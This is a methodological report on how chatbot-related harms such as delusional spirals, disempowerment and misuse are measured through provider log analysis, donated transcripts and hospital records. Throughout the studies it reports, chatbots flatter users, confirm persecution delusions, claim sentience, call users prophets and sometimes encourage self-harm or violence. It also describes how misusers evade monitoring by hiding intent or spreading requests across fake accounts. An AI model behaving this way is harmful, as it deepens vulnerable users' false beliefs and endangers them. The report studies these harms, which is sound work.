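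Analysts can use clustering to find patterns that nobody thought to look for, and classification to estimate a rate, because classification applies a case definition to each conversation.

Anthropic used Clio in the first way to find gaps in its own safety classifiers. Staff compared how often the classifiers flagged each cluster with how worrying a language model judged it to be. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A provider that finds such a gap can write a new definition and count the cases that fit it.

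The size of a cluster is a poor substitute for that count. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation is put in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and provides no option for "nothing", the model will find a fault in all of them. It may label a correct, unhedged answer "overconfidence". The appendix recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to topics, not to judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state.

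An analyst can also run a classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags. This filters out ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes and homework, so the rare cases are more likely to form clusters large enough to publish.

### "Who's in Charge?"

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took this approach. They wanted to know how often conversations with Claude could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. They called this "disempowerment" and divided it into three types:

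- Reality distortion, in which the user comes to hold false beliefs. At the severe level, the AI confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information.
- Value judgement distortion, in which the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, in which the user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages, and acts in ways that conflict with their own values.

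For each type, they measured "potential", meaning that the conversation could have this effect, and separately looked for signs that the effect had occurred. They also rated conditions that might raise the risk, such as emotional attachment to the AI and vulnerability, including being in a crisis.

The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, and passed on 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. The researchers then clustered descriptions of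 the graded conversations to see what they had in common.

| Finding | Share of all conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs of actual value judgement distortion | none detected | 0 |

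Severe potential for the other two types was less common than for reality distortion, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculated that, at the measured rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

In one cluster, Claude confirmed users' claims that they were being watched and persecuted, using phrases such as "smoking gun" and "100% certain". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Users who showed signs of actual reality distortion had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most still held the belief. Those who showed signs of actual action distortion had typically sent a romantic or family message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. A regretted message can do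 real damage, but it is usually far less serious than the harms this report covers, so 0.018% is not a rate of severe injury.

The 0.076% is a share of conversations and is based on what the AI's replies could do, whereas OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% is the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A chatbot whose users write less code could have a higher overall rate even if it behaved exactly like Claude. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so other providers could run the same test on their own logs.

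### How reliable the rates are

In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model excluded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 had rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it excluded the same share of severe reality distortion cases, their true rate would be 0.086%, only slightly higher than the measured 0.076%.

But the test used conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down, and these differ from ordinary ones. The screen passed about 22% of them, three times the share in the main sample, so its loss rate may differ too. The test also treated Opus 4.5's grades as correct, so it could not detect cases that both models missed.

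The grader's accuracy is a bigger concern. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly in 74% of cases. The comparison covered 350 ratings from only 50 conversations, all in English and labelled by one person, with severe cases deliberately overrepresented.

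Grading errors of one severity level can change the severe rate considerably, because moderate cases are far more common. The researchers' analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, of which about 6,000 must have been moderate. If the grader had rated 5% of the truly moderate cases as severe, about 300 of the 1,140 severe ratings would be wrong, and the true severe rate would be about 0.056%. Errors in the other direction could offset this, but 50 conversations are too few to tell whether they do.

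The published intervals do not account for any of these errors. The 95% interval is 0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion and 0.016% to 0.021% for actual action distortion. These intervals are narrow because the sample is large, and they describe only how much the result might vary if the same models graded another random sample. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

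### Are the actual-harm rates a lower bound?

Sharma and colleagues argue that the rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually does not know that it is false. Both points are convincing. The study could also undercount because the grader assessed each conversation separately, so it could miss a delusion that built up over several weeks in chats that each looked unremarkable. The study also cannot show how many people the 720 conversations represent.

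A figure is a lower bound only if missed cases outnumber false positives. The researchers looked for actual action distortion in about 13,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of them, those errors would account for about 260 of the 270 reported cases. The reality distortion figure is more robust, because it would take a false-positive rate of about 10% to produce all 720 cases.

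Sharma and colleagues checked these graders on only a handful of real examples, adjusting the instructions until the results matched their own judgement. They argue that a grader prone to false positives would have made many obvious mistakes when they searched a larger set of conversations for those examples. This argument makes a very high false-positive rate unlikely, but a rate of 2% could easily go unnoticed. By the rule of three, finding no false flags in about 150 hand-checked non-cases would rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence.

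Some false positives would be hard to recognise from the text alone. A woman whose former husband really is following her may write similar messages to someone with a delusion of persecution. A user may also claim to have sent a message that they never sent. The actual-harm rates are plausible lower bounds, more so for reality distortion than for action distortion, but the study does not establish that either rate is a lower bound.

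### The upward trend

Sharma and colleagues also measured change over time, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

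The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. The researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The people who rate conversations may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users have reason to complain about broken code, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, so a growing habit of rewarding agreeable replies could have a similar effect. The data are good evidence that conversations with such potential became more common among rated conversations. To show a trend across all conversations,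 Anthropic would need to grade a new random sample at regular intervals with the same models and instructions.

### People who hide their purpose

Criminals have good reason to disguise what they are doing, whereas people in distress often describe their problems openly. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio can miss misuse if users misrepresent their intentions or spread the misuse over several requests to different models. "Who's in Charge?" does not measure deliberate misuse, because it screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

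Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that violated its election rules. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, which is consistent with a long-run average of two to twelve in samples of that size. The count would probably miss a campaign worker who asked for a persuasive speech "for a class", and it could wrongly include a student with a real assignment.

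Organised groups spread their activity over many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns to copy the abilities of its models, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. A hundred fake accounts that send similar requests look like a hundred users and so meet the minimum cluster size, while a single person in serious danger does not. Clio has uncovered such networks, including one that produced spam for search engines without any single conversation breaking the rules.

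Some misuse takes place where the provider keeps no logs. Under some business customers' contracts, Anthropic does not retain their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen customer credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring the traffic. Anthropic plans to store the data in systems that the customer controls, so that safety checks can run without Anthropic holding the records. The published studies of Claude's consumer users exclude these customers anyway.

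Banned users can also move to another provider, or run a freely available model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. A provider that gets better at catching criminals may then report a falling rate of misuse while the total across all models stays the same. Distinguishing a real decline from a move elsewhere would require comparable counts from several providers, and even these would miss misuse of models that people run on their own computers.

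## Transcripts and accounts donated by people who were harmed

Outsiders cannot read a provider's chat logs, but users can download their own conversations, and they or their relatives can donate the transcripts to researchers. A donated transcript can cover years of conversation, and the donor can explain what happened outside the chat. But people who come forward because of harm differ from other users, and probably from most other harmed users too.

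Much of this evidence comes through the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group. Mills Rodrigo recounts that its founder, Etienne Brisson, took up the subject when his uncle, who had been stable, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and started cutting off relatives. By June 2026 the group had almost 450 stories from 31 countries. Brisson hopes the collection will compel governments to regulate chatbots, and he acknowledges its selection bias. He estimates that only about 5% of the cases began with someone seeking therapy, but a group that recruited through therapists might well get a much higher figure.

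### How a transcript becomes data

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some of these users responded to an online survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that asked volunteers to describe their experience and upload their logs. The researchers advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, which obtained consent and had identifiers removed before the researchers saw them. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases referred further donors.

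Software then searched the logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers and replaced them with invented ones. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, because a user who edits a message or asks for a new answer starts a new branch. The researchers kept only one branch of each tree, so the data omit some replies that users saw.

The researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse, and logs with no evidence of delusions. Because of that last exclusion, the study cannot show how common delusions are, even among people who volunteered.

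A team that included a psychiatrist and a psychology professor read samples of the logs and drew up 53 candidate codes, which they reduced to 28. One code covers users who endorse a delusion, and another covers chatbots that claim to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, read each message with the three before it and gave the message a score from 0 to 10 for how well it matched each code. A score of seven usually counted as a match, but the codes on self-harm and violence and a few others required nine.

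To check the labels, human raters read 560 messages. For each code, half were messages the model had flagged and half were random. The model agreed with the majority of three raters 77.9% of the time. Given how often each applied the codes, they would have agreed on about 48.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

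Moore and colleagues report an unrounded kappa of 0.566 for the model, and a similar measure of agreement among the human raters was 0.613. On the random messages alone, which better resemble the logs as a whole, the model's kappa fell to 0.448. It flagged 49 of those 280 messages, while the human majority flagged 25. Averaged over the codes, the model may therefore flag these behaviours about twice as often as people would.

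### What the 19 logs contain

The findings are much more reliable for some codes than for others. The table shows some of the published shares alongside the number of flags that human raters upheld when they checked 20 messages per code.

| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Flags that human raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
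| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience seems reliable. The figure for grand significance is doubtful, because if only 4 in 13 flags are correct, the share of messages flagged correctly is closer to 12% than 37.5%. Thirteen flags are too few to be sure.

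The 15.5% is the average of the 19 users' individual rates, so a person who donated 125 messages counts as much as one who donated 121,415. The researchers selected these users because their logs contained delusions. If one user in 1,000 had a log like these, all users wrote equally often, and nobody else wrote anything delusional, 0.0155% of all users' messages would be delusional. OpenAI, using a different definition, estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

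Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 for violence. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent ones, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%.

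These percentages are less reliable than the hand-checking makes them seem, because the researchers did not check all the chatbot's replies in the same way. In the sample they checked, human raters upheld only three of the ten flags for facilitating self-harm and three of the ten for facilitating violence. The messages also came from very few people. Only three users wrote five or more messages with suicidal thoughts, and only two wrote that many with violent ones. The logs still show that such replies occurred. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, told the chatbot of plans to kill the company's employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend and take revenge afterwards. The study also includes a user who died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

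### Accounts written from memory

Far more people will fill in a form than share their private conversations. Morrin and colleagues studied written accounts that the Human Line Project collected between August 2025 and February 2026. They screened 237 responses, removed duplicates and those with too little detail, and kept 185. Users wrote 95 of these about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

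Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged whether each account described delusions, and a third rater settled disagreements. In the final coding, 102 accounts (55%) described delusions. The paired raters agreed on 70.8% of accounts (kappa 0.52), so the third rater decided roughly 54 cases. Short accounts often leave out how firmly the person held a belief or whether they ever doubted it.

Four accounts, about 2% of the total, reported a death by suicide. This is not a death rate, because bereaved relatives have an unusually strong reason to write. Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025, soon after an update made GPT-4o more flattering, but growing use of chatbots could produce the same pattern.

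Users and relatives gave very different pictures:

| Feature coded as present | Accounts by users (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |

Some of these differences come from the forms. The form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated but none about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% covers only diagnoses that relatives mentioned unprompted. The differences also depend on what relatives know. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped seeing his friends without ever reading what the chatbot told him.

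A hospital admission is a definite event that both users and relatives are likely to know about, so the near-equal admission rates suggest that relatives were not, on the whole, describing much more severe cases. This makes the wording of the forms and users' loss of insight more likely explanations for the larger gaps. The evidence is weak, because the two sets of accounts describe different people. A study that collected accounts of the same episode from both a user and a relative could measure what each leaves out.

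The accounts and the transcripts are not independent evidence, because both studies drew on the Human Line Project. Some of the same people may appear in both, and anything that attracts a particular kind of person to the group will skew both samples in the same direction.

### What the 55% could mean

The share of accounts that describe delusions depends on how common delusions are among harmed users and on who decides to report. Let d be the share of all harmed users who have delusions, and suppose they are w times as likely to report as other harmed users. The share with delusions in the sample, s, is then

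s = w·d ÷ (w·d + 1 − d)

Solving for d gives

d = s ÷ (s + w(1 − s))

If people with delusions are 20 times as likely to report as other harmed users, d is 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 20 × 0.45), or about 6%.

| How likely people with delusions are to report, compared with other harmed users | Share of all harmed users with delusions |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 71% |
| Equally likely | 55% |
| 5 times as likely | 20% |
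| 20 times as likely | 6% |

The value of w may be high because news coverage has concentrated on delusions, and a person who became anxious or lost money on bad advice may never hear of a support group known for "delusional spirals". But among people writing about themselves, loss of insight could push w below one. The accounts cannot show which effect is larger.

Even with a correct value of w, we could estimate only the mix of harms, not the number of people harmed, because nobody knows what fraction of harmed users report. The 185 accounts would represent 1,850 people if one in ten reported, and 185,000 if one in 1,000 did. Morrin and colleagues therefore present their study as an early warning of possible harm, and don't estimate its prevalence or make claims about its cause.

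### Why harmed users need a comparison group

In 18 of the 19 transcripts, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Whether this suggests that such claims are dangerous depends on how often unharmed users see them. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of exposure among harmed users by the odds among unharmed ones. Among the harmed users, the odds are 18 to 1. If half of comparable unharmed users had seen such claims, the odds ratio would be 18, a very strong association. If 90% had seen them, it would be 2. If 95% had, it would be about 1, meaning almost no association.

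Similar behaviour seems to be common. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 users who were not selected for harm and estimated that ChatGPT "anthropomorphized" itself, or presented itself as humanlike, in 47.1% of its messages, more than twice the 21.2% for claims of sentience in the harmed users' logs. Because the definitions differ, the comparison does not show that harmed users saw less of this behaviour. A high percentage means little without a control group coded under the same rules.

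The comparison also has to account for how much people used the chatbot. The 19 donors received an average of about 11,000 chatbot messages each. If a chatbot made a strange claim once in every 1,000 replies, a person with 11,000 replies would almost certainly see one, while a person with 200 would have an 18% chance. The chatbot would then look more dangerous in heavy users' transcripts, even if its rate of strange claims was the same for everyone.

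Selection can also create associations that do not exist among users at large, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Moore and colleagues noticed two groups among their donors, some who made fantastical discoveries with a chatbot they regarded as a partner, and others who formed romantic relationships with one. These might be two distinct kinds of delusional episode, but selection could produce a similar split even if the two experiences were unrelated. Suppose that among 10,000 heavy users, 10% have a chatbot romance and, independently, 10% believe they have made a great discovery. About 900 have only a romance, 900 have only a discovery, 100 have both, and 8,100 have neither. If 5% of the people with at least one come forward, and nobody else does, the researchers receive 45 logs with only a romance, 45 with only a discovery and 5 with both. In this sample, everyone without a romance believes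 they have made a discovery, compared with 10% of those with a romance. This difference appears only because the sample leaves out the people with neither.

### What donated transcripts can support

A transcript records the order of events, so researchers can compare a person with their earlier self, which removes differences in genes, upbringing and medical history. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 people's logs to test whether a delusional message from the person or the chatbot makes later ones from either more likely.

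In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds of further delusional messages, and the effect fades as the conversation continues. The estimated effect of the user on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger effect. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the greatest accumulated effect on what it wrote next. A version of the model with no influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse.

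If these estimates are right, users usually introduce a delusional idea and the chatbot sustains it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a message can predict the next one without causing it. A user who has not slept for three nights may become more delusional whatever the chatbot writes, and the chatbot's replies may simply reflect this. Comparing people with themselves does not rule out causes that change during the conversation, such as lost sleep or drugs. The labels could also exaggerate the link, because the labelling model was given the preceding messages and may have labelled an ambiguous message delusional when it followed a delusional reply. The check on user messages covered only 20 messages and found eight correct flags, four false ones and two misses.

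Transcripts are also a good source of hypotheses. In one analysis, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The analysis did not fully separate differences between users from changes within one user's chats, so a few people who flirted and also wrote for hours could produce this result. A provider could test whether romance prolongs conversations by randomly giving some users a version of the chatbot that declines it, then comparing how long they and other users keep chatting.

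The most immediately practical use of donated transcripts is to turn them into tests. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages from 18 donors. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which another model grades for 16 behaviours. The test then returns to the original transcript, so it measures how a model responds to a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong.

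GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour, which includes endorsing false beliefs and claiming sentience. The original chatbots' replies had scored 86.2%. Part of this apparent improvement is due to selection, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran the same passages through GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it scored only 50.3%. GPT-4o ran without the original product's memory and hidden instructions, which may also have lowered its score. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the 50.3% score, and it still does much better.

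Longer histories made some results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A provider that tests only short exchanges could miss this. Eighteen donors cannot represent all harmed users, but the main comparisons between model sizes and generations kept the same direction when the researchers left out any one donor.

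### Recruiting people before any harm

A donation panel avoids some of these problems by recruiting ordinary users and collecting everything they have written. In a study by Karnam and colleagues, participants requested their ChatGPT histories under the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to the personal data that companies hold on them. They received $5 for donating their conversations, which contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants wrote most of these before they knew of the study, so they had little reason to change their behaviour for an audience. Users of the public WildChat collection, by contrast, know in advance that others will read their chats.

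Such a panel is still selective. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and only four of their 300 participants were 65 or older. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, which uses full histories from 1,252 people in four countries, reports that its sample is not demographically representative. Many people also refuse or drop out. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 recruits (27%) completed the work and donated their ChatGPT history. People whose logs contain a breakdown may be especially reluctant to donate.

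Panel size is a greater obstacle for rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a panel of 1,252 people has about a 12% chance of containing a single case. To find 19 cases, as many as the Human Line Project and the survey supplied, researchers would need about 190,000 donors. At $5 each, that would cost nearly $1 million. With a completion rate of 27%, researchers would have to recruit more than 700,000 people.

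A case-control study is far cheaper. Researchers would recruit harmed users from support groups and clinics and unharmed users from a panel, then code both groups' logs using the same instructions. They would match the groups on product, period and amount of use. About 19 cases and a few hundred controls could be enough to detect a strong association but not a weak one.

The cases would still need to come forward for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Suppose harmed users whose chatbot claimed to be sentient are three times as likely to donate as other harmed users, because their story is stranger. Claims of sentience would then have an odds ratio of 3 even if they had no effect on risk. Recruiting patients through hospitals, without mentioning AI harm in the invitation, would reduce this error.

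Researchers can also collect conversations through browser extensions. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, could use one to export their logs after removing sensitive passages. Long-standing users, single people and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely. The researchers adjusted the results with a Heckman correction, which models each person's chance of donating. The data cannot fully test the correction's assumptions about people's unmeasured reasons for donating.

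Other extensions record use as it happens. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes one that asks people to reflect on a chatbot conversation right after it ends and again when a related email follows. Researchers tested it for two weeks with eight people, who all used Chrome and Gmail. This method can capture reactions that people would forget within months, but it misses conversations on a phone, and constant reminders of the study may change how people use the chatbot.

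Following people over time would show whether heavy use came before the illness or after it, but many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and got answers from only 439 of them (37%) about a year later. If 24 of the original users had suffered a serious crisis during that year and were half as likely as the others to answer the second survey, only about four or five would have answered. Adjusting for dropout with data from the first survey would not account for the rest if they had seemed well at the time. Researchers could learn what happened to some of them by asking at the outset for a relative's contact details and permission to consult medical records.

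### Pairing logs with treatment records

One case shows why medical records help. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. According to UCSF, which treated her, ChatGPT told her that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Her doctors knew she had slept little and was taking prescribed stimulants, both risk factors for psychosis. Someone with only the transcript might have blamed the chatbot alone.

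UCSF (2026) announced in January that it would work with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. By autumn, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma and his team were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs, but his account in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* included no results.

The design has several advantages over an appeal for people who were harmed. The clinics know how many patients they have invited, so the researchers can compare those who donate with those who refuse. Doctors, not the donors, make the diagnosis. Patients can donate without believing that a chatbot harmed them, and those with depression or anxiety can serve as a comparison for those with psychosis. If the records date the first symptoms, the researchers can also check whether heavy chatbot use began before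 or after the symptoms did.

Full logs could also show patterns that aren't visible in any single message. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who asks ChatGPT about the same ache or pain 20 times a day. Each answer is appropriately reassuring, but the repetition may make her anxiety worse.

The study will still miss people who never seek care, and patients at one university's clinics may differ from those elsewhere. It also cannot estimate how often chatbot users in general become ill, because everyone in it is already a patient. A panel of people outside the clinics, whose mental health was measured and whose logs were coded in the same way, would provide the missing comparison.

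## Searching medical records for AI-related harm

Medical records depend less than donated transcripts on people choosing to come forward, because clinicians write notes on every patient. Hospitals also know how many patients they have treated. Two teams, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched such notes for harm from chatbots. They found 66 cases in records covering about 270,000 patients. Interpreting that number requires some idea of how many cases were never recorded or were missed in the searches.

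### Five steps from harm to a recorded case

Suppose a student becomes convinced that a chatbot is sending him coded messages. A researcher who searches hospital records will count him only if five things happen:

1. He reaches psychiatric care.
2. The chatbot comes up, because he or a relative mentions it or the clinician asks.
3. The clinician writes it down.
4. One of the researcher's search terms matches the note.
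5. The people who read the note judge that the chatbot use was harmful.

If false positives are left aside, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of passing each step:

recorded rate = true rate × P(care) × P(comes up) × P(written down) × P(matched) × P(judged harmful)

Each probability applies only to cases that have passed the steps before it. The researcher finds 33% of cases if all five probabilities are 80%, and 3% if all five are 50%.

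Surveys give some idea of the first two. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of the 184 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 54 (29%, before weighting) had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. People with psychosis are probably more likely to get care, often because somebody else brings them in.

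Many patients don't tell their therapist that they use a chatbot for mental health support. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed Belgians who used chatbots this way, and 64% of the 111 members of the public then in treatment had not told their therapist. The share was 88% among people whose treatment had ended, but some of them may have started using chatbots only afterwards. In a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 82.5% of people who had used AI before a medical visit said they had not told a physician. The survey did not confirm that they had gone on to see one, so this figure is not a true rate of non-disclosure.

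None of these surveys sampled people with delusions. A patient with a delusion about a chatbot may talk about it constantly, but he will not mention it if he believes the chatbot has sworn him to secrecy.

A clinician who does learn that a patient uses a chatbot may write too little for anyone to classify the case later. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, gives "uses ChatGPT" as an example of a note with little clinical value. It recommends recording how long the patient uses the chatbot, what they use it for, and how it affects their beliefs and daily life.

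Reviewers might disagree about whether to count a case as harm from a chatbot, even when the note is full. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for example, describes a British patient whose doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

Nobody has measured the five probabilities among harmed users, so the figures below are only assumptions.

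| Step | High assumption | Low assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The person reaches psychiatric care | 80% | 30% |
| Chatbot use comes up | 60% | 20% |
| The clinician writes it down | 80% | 40% |
| A search term matches the note | 90% | 55% |
| Reviewers judge the use harmful | 90% | 70% |
| **Share of true cases counted** | **31%** | **0.9%** |

There are about three true cases for every recorded one under the high assumptions, and about 108 under the low assumptions. The results differ by a factor of 34, even though no single step differs by more than a factor of three between the columns.

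The probabilities also vary with the kind of harm, which creates selection bias. A patient on a locked ward talks to staff every day and has a thick file, while someone whose anxiety has slowly worsened may see a doctor for ten minutes. Selection is even stronger in legal records. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* analysed 29 judicial decisions about people with AI-related delusions, and 69% involved violence towards others. This percentage cannot be applied to patients in general, because forensic psychiatry deals largely with people whom the authorities consider dangerous.

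### The Danish study

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Østergaard carried out the first large search, using records from the Central Denmark Region's public psychiatric service, which covers about 1.4 million residents. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and later in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*.

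| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients treated, September 2022 to June 2025 | 53,974 |
| Clinical notes on those patients | 10.7 million |
| Notes that matched a search term | 181 |
| Patients with a matching note | 126 |
| Patients with potentially harmful chatbot use | 38 |
| Of these, patients whose delusions had worsened | 11 |

The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. Two researchers read the matching notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. After delusions, the most common problems were suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury (six patients) and eating disorders that worsened as patients fixated on counting calories with a chatbot (five patients).

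Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the team also found 32 patients whose use seemed constructive. They had used chatbots to understand their symptoms, as informal talk therapy, or for company. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. Comparing the 38 with the 32 doesn't show how the risks of chatbots compare with the benefits, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it explained a diagnosis well.

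The average Danish patient had about 200 notes, but only one patient in 428 had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Diel, Weber and colleagues (*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 2026) asked new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had. The German patients had different illnesses from the Danish patients and answered later, when more people were using chatbots. But if only 5% of the Danish patients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, that would be about 2,700 people, more than 20 times the 126 whose notes mentioned one.

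The same 38 cases are 0.07% of the patients, 30% of the patients whose notes mention a chatbot, or 0.003% of the region's residents. None of these percentages measures the risk to a patient who uses a chatbot, because the hospital does not know how many patients use one. Olsen and colleagues present the 38 cases as reports compatible with harm and acknowledge that they cannot estimate incidence from their data.

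### The Vanderbilt study

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched a larger set of records for a narrower kind of harm. The researchers selected notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, dated December 2022 to mid-April 2026, that contained AI-related keywords, then kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The study therefore could not count suicidal crises or eating disorders in patients without such a diagnosis.

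Of 215,712 patients, 73 met the criteria. Raters classified 28 as "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking for recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, such as believing that it controls the traffic lights, but no documented chatbot use. Counting every psychotic patient with "AI" in the notes would have given more than twice the true total.

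The raters agreed on 86.1% of classifications, and a third person settled the rest. If that rate applies to all 73 patients, the third person decided about ten cases, which is a lot when the main category has only 28 patients.

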